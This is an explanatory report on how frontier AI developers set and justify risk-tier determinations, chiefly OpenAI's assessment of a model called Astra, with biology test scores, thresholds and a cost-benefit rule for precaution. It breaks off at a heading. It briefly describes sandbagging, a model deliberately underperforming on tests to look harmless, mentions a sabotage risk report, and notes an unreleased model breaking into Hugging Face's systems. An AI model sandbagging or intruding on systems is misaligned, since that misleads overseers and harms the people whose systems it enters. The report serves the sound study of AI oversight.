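# How frontier AI developers justify risk-tier determinations before release

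## What is a risk tier, and what do developers' rules say about assigning one?

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

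A risk tier, such as Critical, is a level in a developer's safety framework that commits the developer to set safeguards once a model has a certain ability. The written definition of that ability is called the capability threshold, and the developer's formal decision on whether a model has it is called the determination. In these frameworks, companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models list the dangerous abilities they test for and say what they will do if they find them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed such policies. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, put its own into effect in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have also written theirs. Anthropic (2026) still describes its policy as voluntary, although lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks,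 according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI.

### Ability and risk

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) has two tiers, High and Critical, in each of three areas. High covers abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical covers abilities that open a new route "with no ready precedent". The table paraphrases all six thresholds. In the cybersecurity row, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

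| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in making known weapons, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, once connected to equipment, carries a biological threat through the whole engineering cycle alone |
| Cybersecurity | Removes the bottlenecks to attacks at scale, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Builds working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems with no human help, or invents and executes new attack strategies from a high-level goal |
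| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Automates AI research fully: a superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for months on end |

Each of the six is a claim about what somebody could do with the model, or what the model could do alone. None gives a probability or a number of victims. Estimating risk would also require knowing how many people would try to misuse the model, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how much damage a success would do. OpenAI's Capabilities Report covers what the model can do, while its separate Safeguards Report covers the ways the planned release could lead to harm, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. OpenAI could therefore put Astra in its highest tier and, without contradiction, declare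 in the same announcement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days later.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, illustrates the gap between ability and risk. OpenAI wrote it in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. Its Tiers 2 and 3 for biological and cyber threats repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, but the two documents address very different levels of harm. In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the harm starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. The same wording could hardly serve for both if the thresholds were estimates of risk.

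In the biology row, a model counts as helping a novice if it helps more than the tools of 2021 did, even if a rival's model already gives the same help to anyone who asks. A High rating therefore doesn't measure how much danger the release adds. OpenAI considers that added danger later, when it sets the safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI allows itself to lower its own safeguard requirements, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it says publicly that it is doing so, and that it stays more protective than the other developer.

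A framework has tiers only for the abilities on its list. OpenAI tracks an ability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible on the same terms with older tools) and either immediate or irremediable. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI dropped persuasion, which did not fit the criteria, and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. If an OpenAI document gives no tier for nuclear weapons, readers therefore can't infer whether the risk is low or high.

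### What a tier triggers

Before releasing a model rated High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse and security controls that protect the model from theft. The safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that scan conversations for signs of weapons work, and identity checks for users who want fuller access. Before using a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale inside the company, OpenAI must also have protections against the model causing harm without being instructed to.

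At the Critical tier, these duties begin earlier, and the safeguards must exist during development whether or not OpenAI plans a release. In 2025, the company committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had not yet specified them, and it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that tier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision was still under way on August 18, 2026, when Astra was close to the Critical threshold. (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models; another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into its systems.) OpenAI used the 2025 definitions for its September determination.

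In August, OpenAI paused only part of its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run, while smaller-scale training continued. On a strict reading, OpenAI's commitment to halt did not yet apply, because the company had not yet determined that Astra was Critical. It made that determination on September 1 and also judged the safeguards sufficient. The timing of a developer's determination can therefore affect whether a commitment to halt applies.

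For users, the tier mostly means limits on access. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, then widen access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also warned customers that the new monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

### The vocabulary of the tests

Developers report their determinations in a system card, a document they publish with a model to describe its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful example because it contains nearly all of the field's terms.

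Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test, through prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. When a model fails a test, it may be unable to do the task, or the testers may not have drawn the ability out. OpenAI aims to match what a determined attacker could extract, and it treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. In an October 2024 review of its first year of testing, recorded in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

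Refusals create a similar ambiguity, because a model that declines to answer a question about viruses may still know the answer. Developers can test a helpful-only model, which is a version without the training to refuse, or they can use a refusal-adjusted score, which counts every refusal as a correct answer and so gives an upper estimate of ability. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, the adjustment raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%. This moved it above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%, the score OpenAI treats as a sign that the capability may be present. OpenAI used the adjusted score.

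Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The High threshold in biology is defined in terms of uplift, which can be tested directly by having novices attempt laboratory work, some with the model and some without. Such studies take time and money, and most of the evidence in a system card comes instead from question sets used as a proxy for laboratory work. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion about Astra in biology.

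Question sets also become less informative over time. Saturation occurs when models score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes them. Contamination occurs when a test's material or answers appear in a model's training data. Both can affect the same test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, and OpenAI suspected that exposure to historical flaws had inflated the score. Scores can also be too low because of sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance in a test, which would make a dangerous model look harmless. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, the framework allows for either an elicitation method that overcomes it or a cautious upper bound in place of the raw score.

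### How OpenAI reaches a determination

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, makes the first judgment. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before release, and the group receives the results in the Capabilities Report. It can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which may include expert attempts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or assessments by outsiders. The group considers the test scores but isn't bound by them, because OpenAI reserves room for a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This discretion is sound because a high score on a bad test is weak evidence, but it would also let the group explain away a high score on a good test.

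The group makes recommendations, and OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decisions. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, can review leadership's decisions and demand reports on them, and the board can reverse them. Under these rules, a release stops if leadership or the board concludes that the safeguards are not good enough for the tier, but no tier blocks a release by itself.

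The rules are less clear about who bears the burden of proof. Under the 2025 framework, the group may conclude that a model lacks a capability if the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds. If the evidence is mixed, the framework offers only the option of gathering more. The Frontier Governance Framework of 2026 is somewhat clearer. In it, OpenAI reports that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". It adds that some tests can help rule out a capability, but that a high score on them does not establish that the model has it. In practice, then, the burden has fallen on anyone who claims that a model is below the threshold. But OpenAI presents this as an example of what it has done, which is less binding than a rule.

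### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic began with a stricter scheme. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy paired capability levels with packages of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the next package was ready, according to GovAI. Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, still included this promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

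Version 2.2 also stated the burden of proof more plainly than OpenAI's framework did. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to have reached the threshold, or else act as though it had. The evidence was to include tests, an account of how the harm might occur, and a forecast of how much the test results might rise with better elicitation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision.

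This kind of burden becomes harder to meet as models improve. Anthropic's early policy called for testing with a margin, so that a model would still be safe after a sixfold scale-up. In its October 2024 review, the company conceded that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. By February 10, 2026, the determinations themselves had become harder to make. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Along with the determination, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which is roughly what it would have had to do if it had found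 that the model crossed the threshold.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026. The new version requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for its own safety work, and periodic Risk Reports that assess the danger from all its deployed models together. A separate chapter covers what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, as distinct from what the company undertakes alone, and an appendix contains commitments that relate to competitors. The policy no longer relies on a series of levels with a pause at each, but it keeps thresholds. The two for chemistry and biology are CB-1, for helping people with basic training make known weapons, and CB-2, for replacing the rare expertise that novel weapons require. Thresholds now inform an argument about overall risk, whereas crossing one used to trigger a response more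 automatically.

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the newest version is 3.4, effective July 8. Even small changes in wording can affect whether the same model meets a threshold. Version 3.0 described the threshold for AI research as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done, which are very different bars because doubling researchers' output need not double the speed of the field. Version 3.1, in April, settled on the speed of progress. In version 3.3, in May, Anthropic redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons so that it would "better track the threat model of concern".

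Version 3.1 clarifies that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy does not require it. Under the first policy, a pause was a duty that followed from a risk determination, but much of that duty is now discretionary. Version 3.2 added some outside pressure through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of Anthropic's shareholders that elects part of its board. The trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and approves the choice of reviewers, though neither power lets it veto a release.

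### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Shanghai

Google DeepMind's counterpart to a tier is the Critical Capability Level, which its Frontier Safety Framework defines as a level of ability at which a model may, without mitigations, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The third version of the framework, from September 2025, has such levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. Its distinctive feature is an "alert threshold", set on Google DeepMind's tests below the critical level so that a model should reach it before it has the dangerous ability. Google DeepMind presumes that a model below the threshold lacks the ability, and gives a model that reaches it a closer assessment and a response plan. If the model has reached the critical level, the burden shifts to the developers, who must write a safety case, a reasoned argument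 with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before an external launch. For the levels that concern AI research, large-scale internal use needs the same review.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which OpenAI credits with shaping its own criteria for what to track, instead defined tiers by working backwards from catastrophic outcomes. A model was critical if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the listed scenarios, and high if it would help significantly but not be enough. Meta committed to stopping development of a critical model, and to withholding release of a high one until mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. A high rating therefore blocks release more or less by definition, because the tier a model ends up in already reflects its safeguards. For the same reason, Meta's "high"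 is not comparable to OpenAI's "High".

xAI, the developer of Grok, went further from the idea of a capability threshold. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 the main numerical criteria concern conduct. The model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, on subjects such as biological weapons, and should lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Those figures are easy to check, which is a real merit. They measure how well the safeguards hold, however, and a very capable model with good refusals would pass.

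The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Green permits routine deployment with continuous monitoring, yellow requires stronger mitigations and controlled deployment, and red calls for suspending development, deployment or both. A "yellow line" of early-warning indicators and a "red line" of intolerable outcomes mark the borders between zones. The assessment covers the model's abilities, the setting in which people will use it and the likely source of the threat, so a zone is closer to an estimate of risk than OpenAI's High or Critical level is.

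### Five things a developer can say

All these rules lead up to a verdict, and verdicts come in several strengths that are easy to run together. Let T be the proposition that a model meets some capability threshold. A developer can then say any of the following:

- The model meets the threshold. This asserts T.
- The model is one that the developer treats as meeting the threshold. This announces a decision about safeguards and leaves T open.
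- The developer cannot rule out that the model meets it. This reports that the evidence against T is not strong enough.
- The developer has ruled it out. This asserts that T is false.
- The model may meet it, and testing continues. This is a preliminary announcement, and a formal verdict should follow.

We can think of the developer as assigning a probability to T. "Meets" means the probability is above a high bar, and "ruled out" means it is below a low one. "Cannot rule out" means only that it is above the low bar, which covers everything from a few per cent to near certainty. OpenAI's framework gives no figure for either bar. So when a company says it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, readers learn something about the state of the evidence but very little about how likely the capability is.

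A developer makes a precautionary determination when it treats a model as if it met the threshold, whether or not it believes the model does. It may apply High safeguards while thinking the model probably falls short. Readers can't infer its confidence from the safeguards, because it would apply the same ones if it were sure the model met the threshold.

OpenAI's statements about Astra covered nearly the whole range of certainty within a month. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. It also called the assessment preliminary and said that it had not classified the model as Critical, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported three days later. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that Astra "may meet" the threshold.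 In the same post, it also wrote that it had "determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability", which uses the verb of a formal decision to describe a possibility. On September 1, it stated that Astra meets the threshold. OpenAI had required monitoring since August 7 whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, in keeping with its rule that work on safeguards starts once a model looks likely to cross the threshold.

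Determinations that a model falls below a threshold need the same careful reading. OpenAI ran four tests on Astra for the Critical threshold in biology, found every score below its indicative threshold, and concluded that the model "does not need to be treated as Critical". This again describes how to treat the model, and it is a weaker claim than saying that Astra could not help an expert design a new pathogen. OpenAI described the thresholds on those tests as preliminary and regards the scores as lower bounds. Anthropic stated more firmly that Opus 4.6 does not cross the threshold, but immediately acknowledged that the determination involved a lot of judgment.

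The system card describes one determination in two ways. In the opening of its chapter on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that it determined that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry. A few paragraphs later, it reports that Astra scored above the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, that two of those three may be saturated, and that the model should therefore be "precautionarily treated as High". Anyone who quotes only the opening will report that Astra can help a novice make a biological weapon, when OpenAI concluded from its tests only that it should act as if Astra could.

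## How do test scores become a verdict?

None of the four automated tests behind Astra's High rating in biology measures whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. OpenAI infers the rating from the scores in several steps. It starts with the written threshold and a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and by what route. It then looks along that route for a bottleneck, a hard step at which an attacker would need help, and chooses tests that can stand in for that step. It sets an indicative threshold for each test and combines the results. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Nearly everything in this process is a judgment except Astra's scores and the human scores OpenAI compares them with, which are measurements.

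### From the definition to the tests

The High threshold requires "meaningful" help for novices but does not quantify it, so OpenAI has to make the word concrete in its threat model. For Astra, the company expects the main danger to come from people who keep probing the model for biological information that has both legitimate and harmful uses. It worries less about a single dangerous answer because it supposes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help as things went wrong. Its staff worked through three scenarios in depth, each with a different pathogen and a different kind of attacker. They have not published the scenarios because the details might help an attacker, but they showed them to a few trusted outsiders. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group approves each threat model, so it influences how the threshold is interpreted long before it sees a score.

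The company then hypothesizes that one of the main bottlenecks is practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (what people learn by doing the work and seldom write down). This is plausible, but no test score can correct it if it is wrong. If most attackers would fail at some other step, a model could score very well on every troubleshooting test without making an attack more likely. A model with poor scores could also be dangerous if it helped with a step that nobody tested.

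The next step is to substitute written questions for laboratory work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, built the virology test from 322 questions and left out overtly hazardous material. Each question gives four to ten statements about a laboratory problem, and a model gets credit only if it selects exactly the true ones. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about published procedures altered to include an error, and the model must explain in its own words how to fix the procedure. OpenAI wrote the 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge with Gryphon Scientific, which has experience with dangerous pathogens in national security work. OpenAI has never published these questions. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 procedures from their own work, none of which are available online, and wrote three questions on each.

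All four tests measure whether a model can diagnose a problem that somebody has described competently. A novice might describe the problem badly, fail to notice it, or lack the skill to carry out the advice. In July 2025, OpenAI had seven specialists try a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks. The specialists expected it to benefit especially graduate students with laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and some of the system's errors could have set a semi-experienced person back by months.

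Models have improved since then. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Astra's predecessor outscored every human specialist on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Yet OpenAI treated that model as High only as a precaution. Most of the remaining doubt must therefore be about whether good answers would help a novice succeed, and more test questions, however hard, would do little to resolve it.

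### Where the thresholds come from

The table gives Astra's results on the four tests for the High tier. The refusal-adjusted column counts refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score | Indicative threshold | Basis of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% | Roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virologists |
| ProtocolQA | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs |
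| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% | The experts' most common answer to each question |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs |

On raw scores Astra passes two of the four, virology and TroubleshootingBench. The adjustment adds tacit knowledge. ProtocolQA stays below its threshold either way.

In its framework, OpenAI describes indicative thresholds as levels fixed in advance. This matters because anyone who has already seen a score can choose to set the threshold above or below it. The human scores give the thresholds some basis in data, but someone still has to decide which human a model should match. OpenAI mostly chose the 80th percentile, so a model meets the threshold if it does as well as a strong specialist. That is a reasonable standard for an adviser to a novice, but it doesn't follow from the definition of High, and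 one could argue for the median expert or the best one.

The groups of experts were also small. With twelve people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, and replacing one volunteer could have shifted it noticeably.

OpenAI used a stricter standard for the tacit-knowledge test: the most common answer in a group of experts. This is usually better than any one member's answer because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. The ChatGPT agent system card also gave the 80th percentile for this test, which was 63%. Astra's raw score of 63.33% would have narrowly passed by that standard, without any adjustment for refusals. OpenAI has also changed how it labels the 54% on ProtocolQA. It called this number a consensus of experts in the ChatGPT agent card and the GPT-5.5 card (April 2026), but has called it the 80th percentile since the GPT-5.6 card (July 2026).

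### Counting the refusals

Refusal adjustment changes the result on only one test, the 60 questions on tacit knowledge. It raises Astra's score there by 16 questions, from the equivalent of 38 correct answers to 54, which is above the threshold of 48. The adjusted result accurately reflects the model's ability if Astra could have answered at least ten of those 16 questions correctly.

Astra answered 44 of the 60 questions and got 38 right, or about 86%. At that rate on all 60, it would have comfortably cleared the threshold. But the 16 questions it refused may have been harder than the rest. If it had guessed among the four options on those, it would have gotten about four more right and fallen short.

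In its own evaluation of Astra, which OpenAI summarizes in the system card, SecureBio instead excludes refused questions and computes the share of correct answers among the rest. Assuming refusals earned nothing in the raw scores, this method would give Astra roughly 60% on virology, 43% on ProtocolQA, 86% on tacit knowledge and 57% on TroubleshootingBench. Astra would still pass the same three tests, so the verdict on the High tier doesn't depend on OpenAI's decision to credit every refusal, although it would look weaker if refusals counted as failures.

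With this adjustment, a model's score rises when its developer trains it to refuse more, and a model that declined every question would score 100%. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its reported scores to safety training. An adjusted score can therefore serve as a cautious upper bound on one model's capability, but it is a poor way to compare models.

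A helpful-only model avoids the difficulty. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that seldom refuses, even if that requires a separate variant, and OpenAI used a helpful-only model for Astra's Critical tests.

### Would other thresholds have changed the High verdict?

If OpenAI had used the more lenient threshold of the median expert's score on ProtocolQA (42%, by its 2025 figure), Astra would have passed all four tests on adjusted scores. For Astra to fail all four, OpenAI would have had to double the virology threshold, raise the TroubleshootingBench threshold by about three-quarters and set the tacit knowledge threshold above 90%.

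OpenAI has changed the figure it compares models with in virology. It used an average human score of 40% in 2025, a median expert score of 22.1% in April 2026, and 31% from July. The 40% may reflect a different way of marking the answers, so the three figures may not be directly comparable. Astra's raw score is above all three.

Results from earlier and smaller models show even more clearly that the number of tests passed matters little. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent beat the human baseline on virology but missed the consensus baselines on ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge, and OpenAI still treated it as High. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two other models in Astra's family, each passed two of the four tests according to scores OpenAI published on September 22, 2026, and OpenAI treated both as High. GPT-6 Sol missed the 80% tacit-knowledge threshold by the equivalent of half a question, scoring 79.2%.

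OpenAI suspects that two of the tests, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, are saturated, and is considering retiring both. TroubleshootingBench could be saturated even at a raw score of 48%. OpenAI had already reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on it, and attributed this to saturation and noise. Without those two tests, Astra would have passed one of the remaining two.

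Almost any reasonable set of thresholds would have left Astra in the High tier, so the verdict is in one sense robust. But the thresholds also had little influence on it, because OpenAI applies the tier as a precaution and has done so on weaker scores than Astra's.

### The Critical tier

The definition of Critical concerns experts and novel threats, so OpenAI needs to test for a different bottleneck. It hypothesizes that coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens are among the hard steps, and it tests for design. In all four of its current tests, a model has to predict the results of biological experiments. Three use unpublished data, which the model could not have seen in training. The table gives whichever result from Astra's ordinary or helpful-only version came closest to each threshold, alongside results from two other OpenAI models.

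| What the model must predict | Astra | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of altered viruses used in gene therapy | 0.528 | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.534 |
| Effects of small changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.273 |
| Interactions between viral and animal proteins | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.463 |
| Mutations in an evolving virus of bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.9 |

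The gene-therapy score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the model put all the variants in the right order. The score for the human protein is the share of variation in the results that the model's predictions explain, and the score for viral and animal proteins is a composite. The evolution test score is a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the mutations that appeared. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over mutations, the gap of 3.18 means Astra typically gave those mutations about one twenty-fourth of the probability that a model at the threshold would have given.

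These thresholds have a weaker basis than those for the High tier because they come mostly from opinion. OpenAI set the threshold for gene-therapy viruses on advice from internal and external experts. For the other three, it held rounds of internal discussion and surveyed 14 outside experts. It also used a statistical baseline from related experiments for the evolution test. For each of these three, OpenAI writes that setting a threshold "is difficult", and it expects to change the thresholds and methods as it learns more.

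In April 2026, OpenAI set a threshold of 50% on an older test of protein binding. It argued that biological projects have many steps and errors compound, so a model becomes dangerous only when it succeeds at each step fairly often. By July, after a survey of 20 experts, OpenAI had lowered the threshold to 30% but was still giving the same argument. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish what chance of completing a project is dangerous. Over five steps, a 50% success rate at each gives a 3% chance of completing the project, and a 30% rate gives about 0.2%. In the same months, OpenAI raised the threshold on a DNA-design test from 80% to 90%. Neither change affected a verdict, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.6% and 13.7% on the two tests, and OpenAI has since retired both.

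Of the new tests, Astra came closer to passing the one on gene therapy than those on proteins. It would have passed the gene-therapy test if the threshold had been 12% lower. The threshold would have had to be a third lower for the human protein and two-fifths lower for viral and animal proteins. Passing one test wouldn't have obliged OpenAI to call the model Critical, but the Safety Advisory Group could no longer have cleared it on the automated tests alone.

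### Why a low score proves less than a high one

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, unless the model had already seen the answer or found a shortcut, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't elicit the model's full ability. OpenAI treats a test score as a lower bound on the score a determined attacker could get from the same model. If the test score is above the threshold, the attacker's score would be too. If the test score is below the threshold, the attacker's score could still be above it, so somebody has to estimate how much better elicitation could add. The model is safely below the threshold only if its test score plus the most that better elicitation could add is still below it.

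For the High tier, this is a reason not to let Astra's failure on ProtocolQA cancel its passes elsewhere. For the Critical tier, the conclusion holds only if *g* is smaller than 0.072 on the gene-therapy test, 0.20 on the human protein, and 0.30 on viral and animal proteins.

Refusals probably did not hide much of Astra's ability, because the helpful-only version did slightly better than the ordinary one on viral and animal proteins (0.45 against 0.42) and slightly worse on the human protein (0.35 against 0.40). But on three of the four tests, either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol did better than Astra, which OpenAI calls the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. Some of those differences are tiny and may be noise. On the evolution test, however, where lower scores are better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.35 to Astra's 12.58, and it would be odd if the newer model were really worse at biology.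 Perhaps the testers did not draw out all that Astra could do, or perhaps the test depends on something other than general ability in biology.

The gene-therapy test raises a similar doubt. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra and GPT-6 Sol all scored between 0.528 and 0.534, which suggests that the supplied data or the standard software limits the scores. OpenAI describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol a graphics processor for this test, while the Astra card describes an ordinary processor. It is unclear whether this difference held Astra back, but a determined attacker could supply extra computing power.

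OpenAI has a partial answer to the problem of low scores. If a test is easier than the real task, failing it is stronger evidence that the model can't do the real task. In the human-protein test, the model receives measurements for about half of the protein variants and must predict the others. OpenAI argues that because this is more constrained than open-ended design, poor performance may indicate limited Critical capabilities. The same reasoning supports testing just one bottleneck. If an expert can't develop a novel threat without designing something new, a model that can't help with design can't enable the whole project, even if it is good at everything else.

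That argument covers only half of the Critical definition. The other half concerns a model that completes the whole engineering cycle alone, and OpenAI's wording allows the threat to be one that regulators already list. Such a threat needs no new design, so four low scores on design tests don't rule out a model that could complete the cycle. OpenAI knows there is more to test. After a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, it listed laboratory automation among the key bottlenecks, along with ideation, design, and laboratory and operational assistance.

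Even on design, the outside evidence is mixed. SecureBio found that two versions of Astra were the first models it had tested that generated designable proteins within the limits of its design task. In another SecureBio test, where models rebuild biological AI models from published papers, the helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, against 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results point to progress that is hard to see in OpenAI's own four scores, but they don't show that Astra is Critical, because the tasks are benign and take place on a computer.

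### From the scores to a decision

OpenAI's framework lets the Safety Advisory Group weigh the scores against other evidence, and it contains no rule that three passes out of four make a model High. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly follows its early-warning tests with a holistic assessment and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

Developers also use judgment to decide which tests to run. OpenAI did not run the Critical tests on GPT-6 Luna because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test. This saves effort and is probably safe for a much weaker model. But it assumes that the abilities measured by the High and Critical tests rise and fall together. GPT-6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on virology and TroubleshootingBench but slightly higher on two of the Critical tests.

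If the group's members can't settle a question, the chair decides it before the recommendation goes to leadership. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Astra's High verdict in biology changed little in practice, because OpenAI had applied High safeguards to its leading models since ChatGPT agent and kept them in place. A Critical verdict would have added stricter duties, so the four thresholds for that tier mattered much more, and OpenAI had the least data for setting them.

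## Why do developers treat a model as high-risk without proof?

OpenAI put Astra in the High tier for biology without concluding that the model meets the threshold. A developer can reasonably take this precaution even when it thinks a model probably falls short, because justifying a safeguard takes much less evidence than establishing that the model meets the threshold.

### The decision rule

Suppose a developer has to choose between releasing a model with a tier's safeguards and releasing it without them. Let *p* be the chance that the model meets the capability threshold, *L* the loss to expect if it does and nobody guards it, *r* the share of that loss the safeguards would prevent, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having if

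*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

or, put another way, if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*L* × *r*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is $10 billion, an average that already allows for the possibility that nobody tries to misuse the model. If the safeguards cost $50 million and prevent half of the loss, the break-even value of *p* is $50 million divided by $5 billion, or 1%.

| Chance that the model meets the threshold | Expected loss prevented | Gain after paying for the safeguards | Decision |
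|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $25 million | −$25 million | Release without them |
| 2% | $100 million | $50 million | Apply them |
| 20% | $1 billion | $950 million | Apply them |
| 95% | $4.75 billion | $4.7 billion | Apply them |

A developer applies the same safeguards whether it puts *p* at 2% or 95%, so readers who see the safeguards learn only that it put *p* above 1%. They learn even less as *L* grows relative to *C*, because the break-even point falls. With a loss of $100 billion in the same example, it falls to 0.1%.

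A higher tier requires more expensive safeguards. If they cost $1 billion, perhaps because they include holding back a training run, the break-even point in the first example rises to 20%, unless *L* rises too. This may partly explain why developers classify models as High on thin evidence but investigate further before classifying one as Critical.

Taken literally, the rule would justify safeguards on almost any model, since a large enough *L* makes up for any *p* above zero. In practice, developers wait for some sign of the capability, either in a model's own scores or in the trend across models. Most of *L* would fall on the public, while the developer and its customers bear *C*, so a company that counted only its own losses would act only at a much higher *p*.

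The share *r* is hard to measure. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on difficult prompts from red-teamers (people who try to break a model's safeguards) with PhDs relevant to biosafety. Training alone produced a safe response 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, which OpenAI did not rate High. But the share of prompts answered safely doesn't measure how much harm the training prevents, because an attacker who gets through on the eighth attempt may have lost only a little time. OpenAI therefore adds monitoring and account bans to the training.

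### Claude Opus 4

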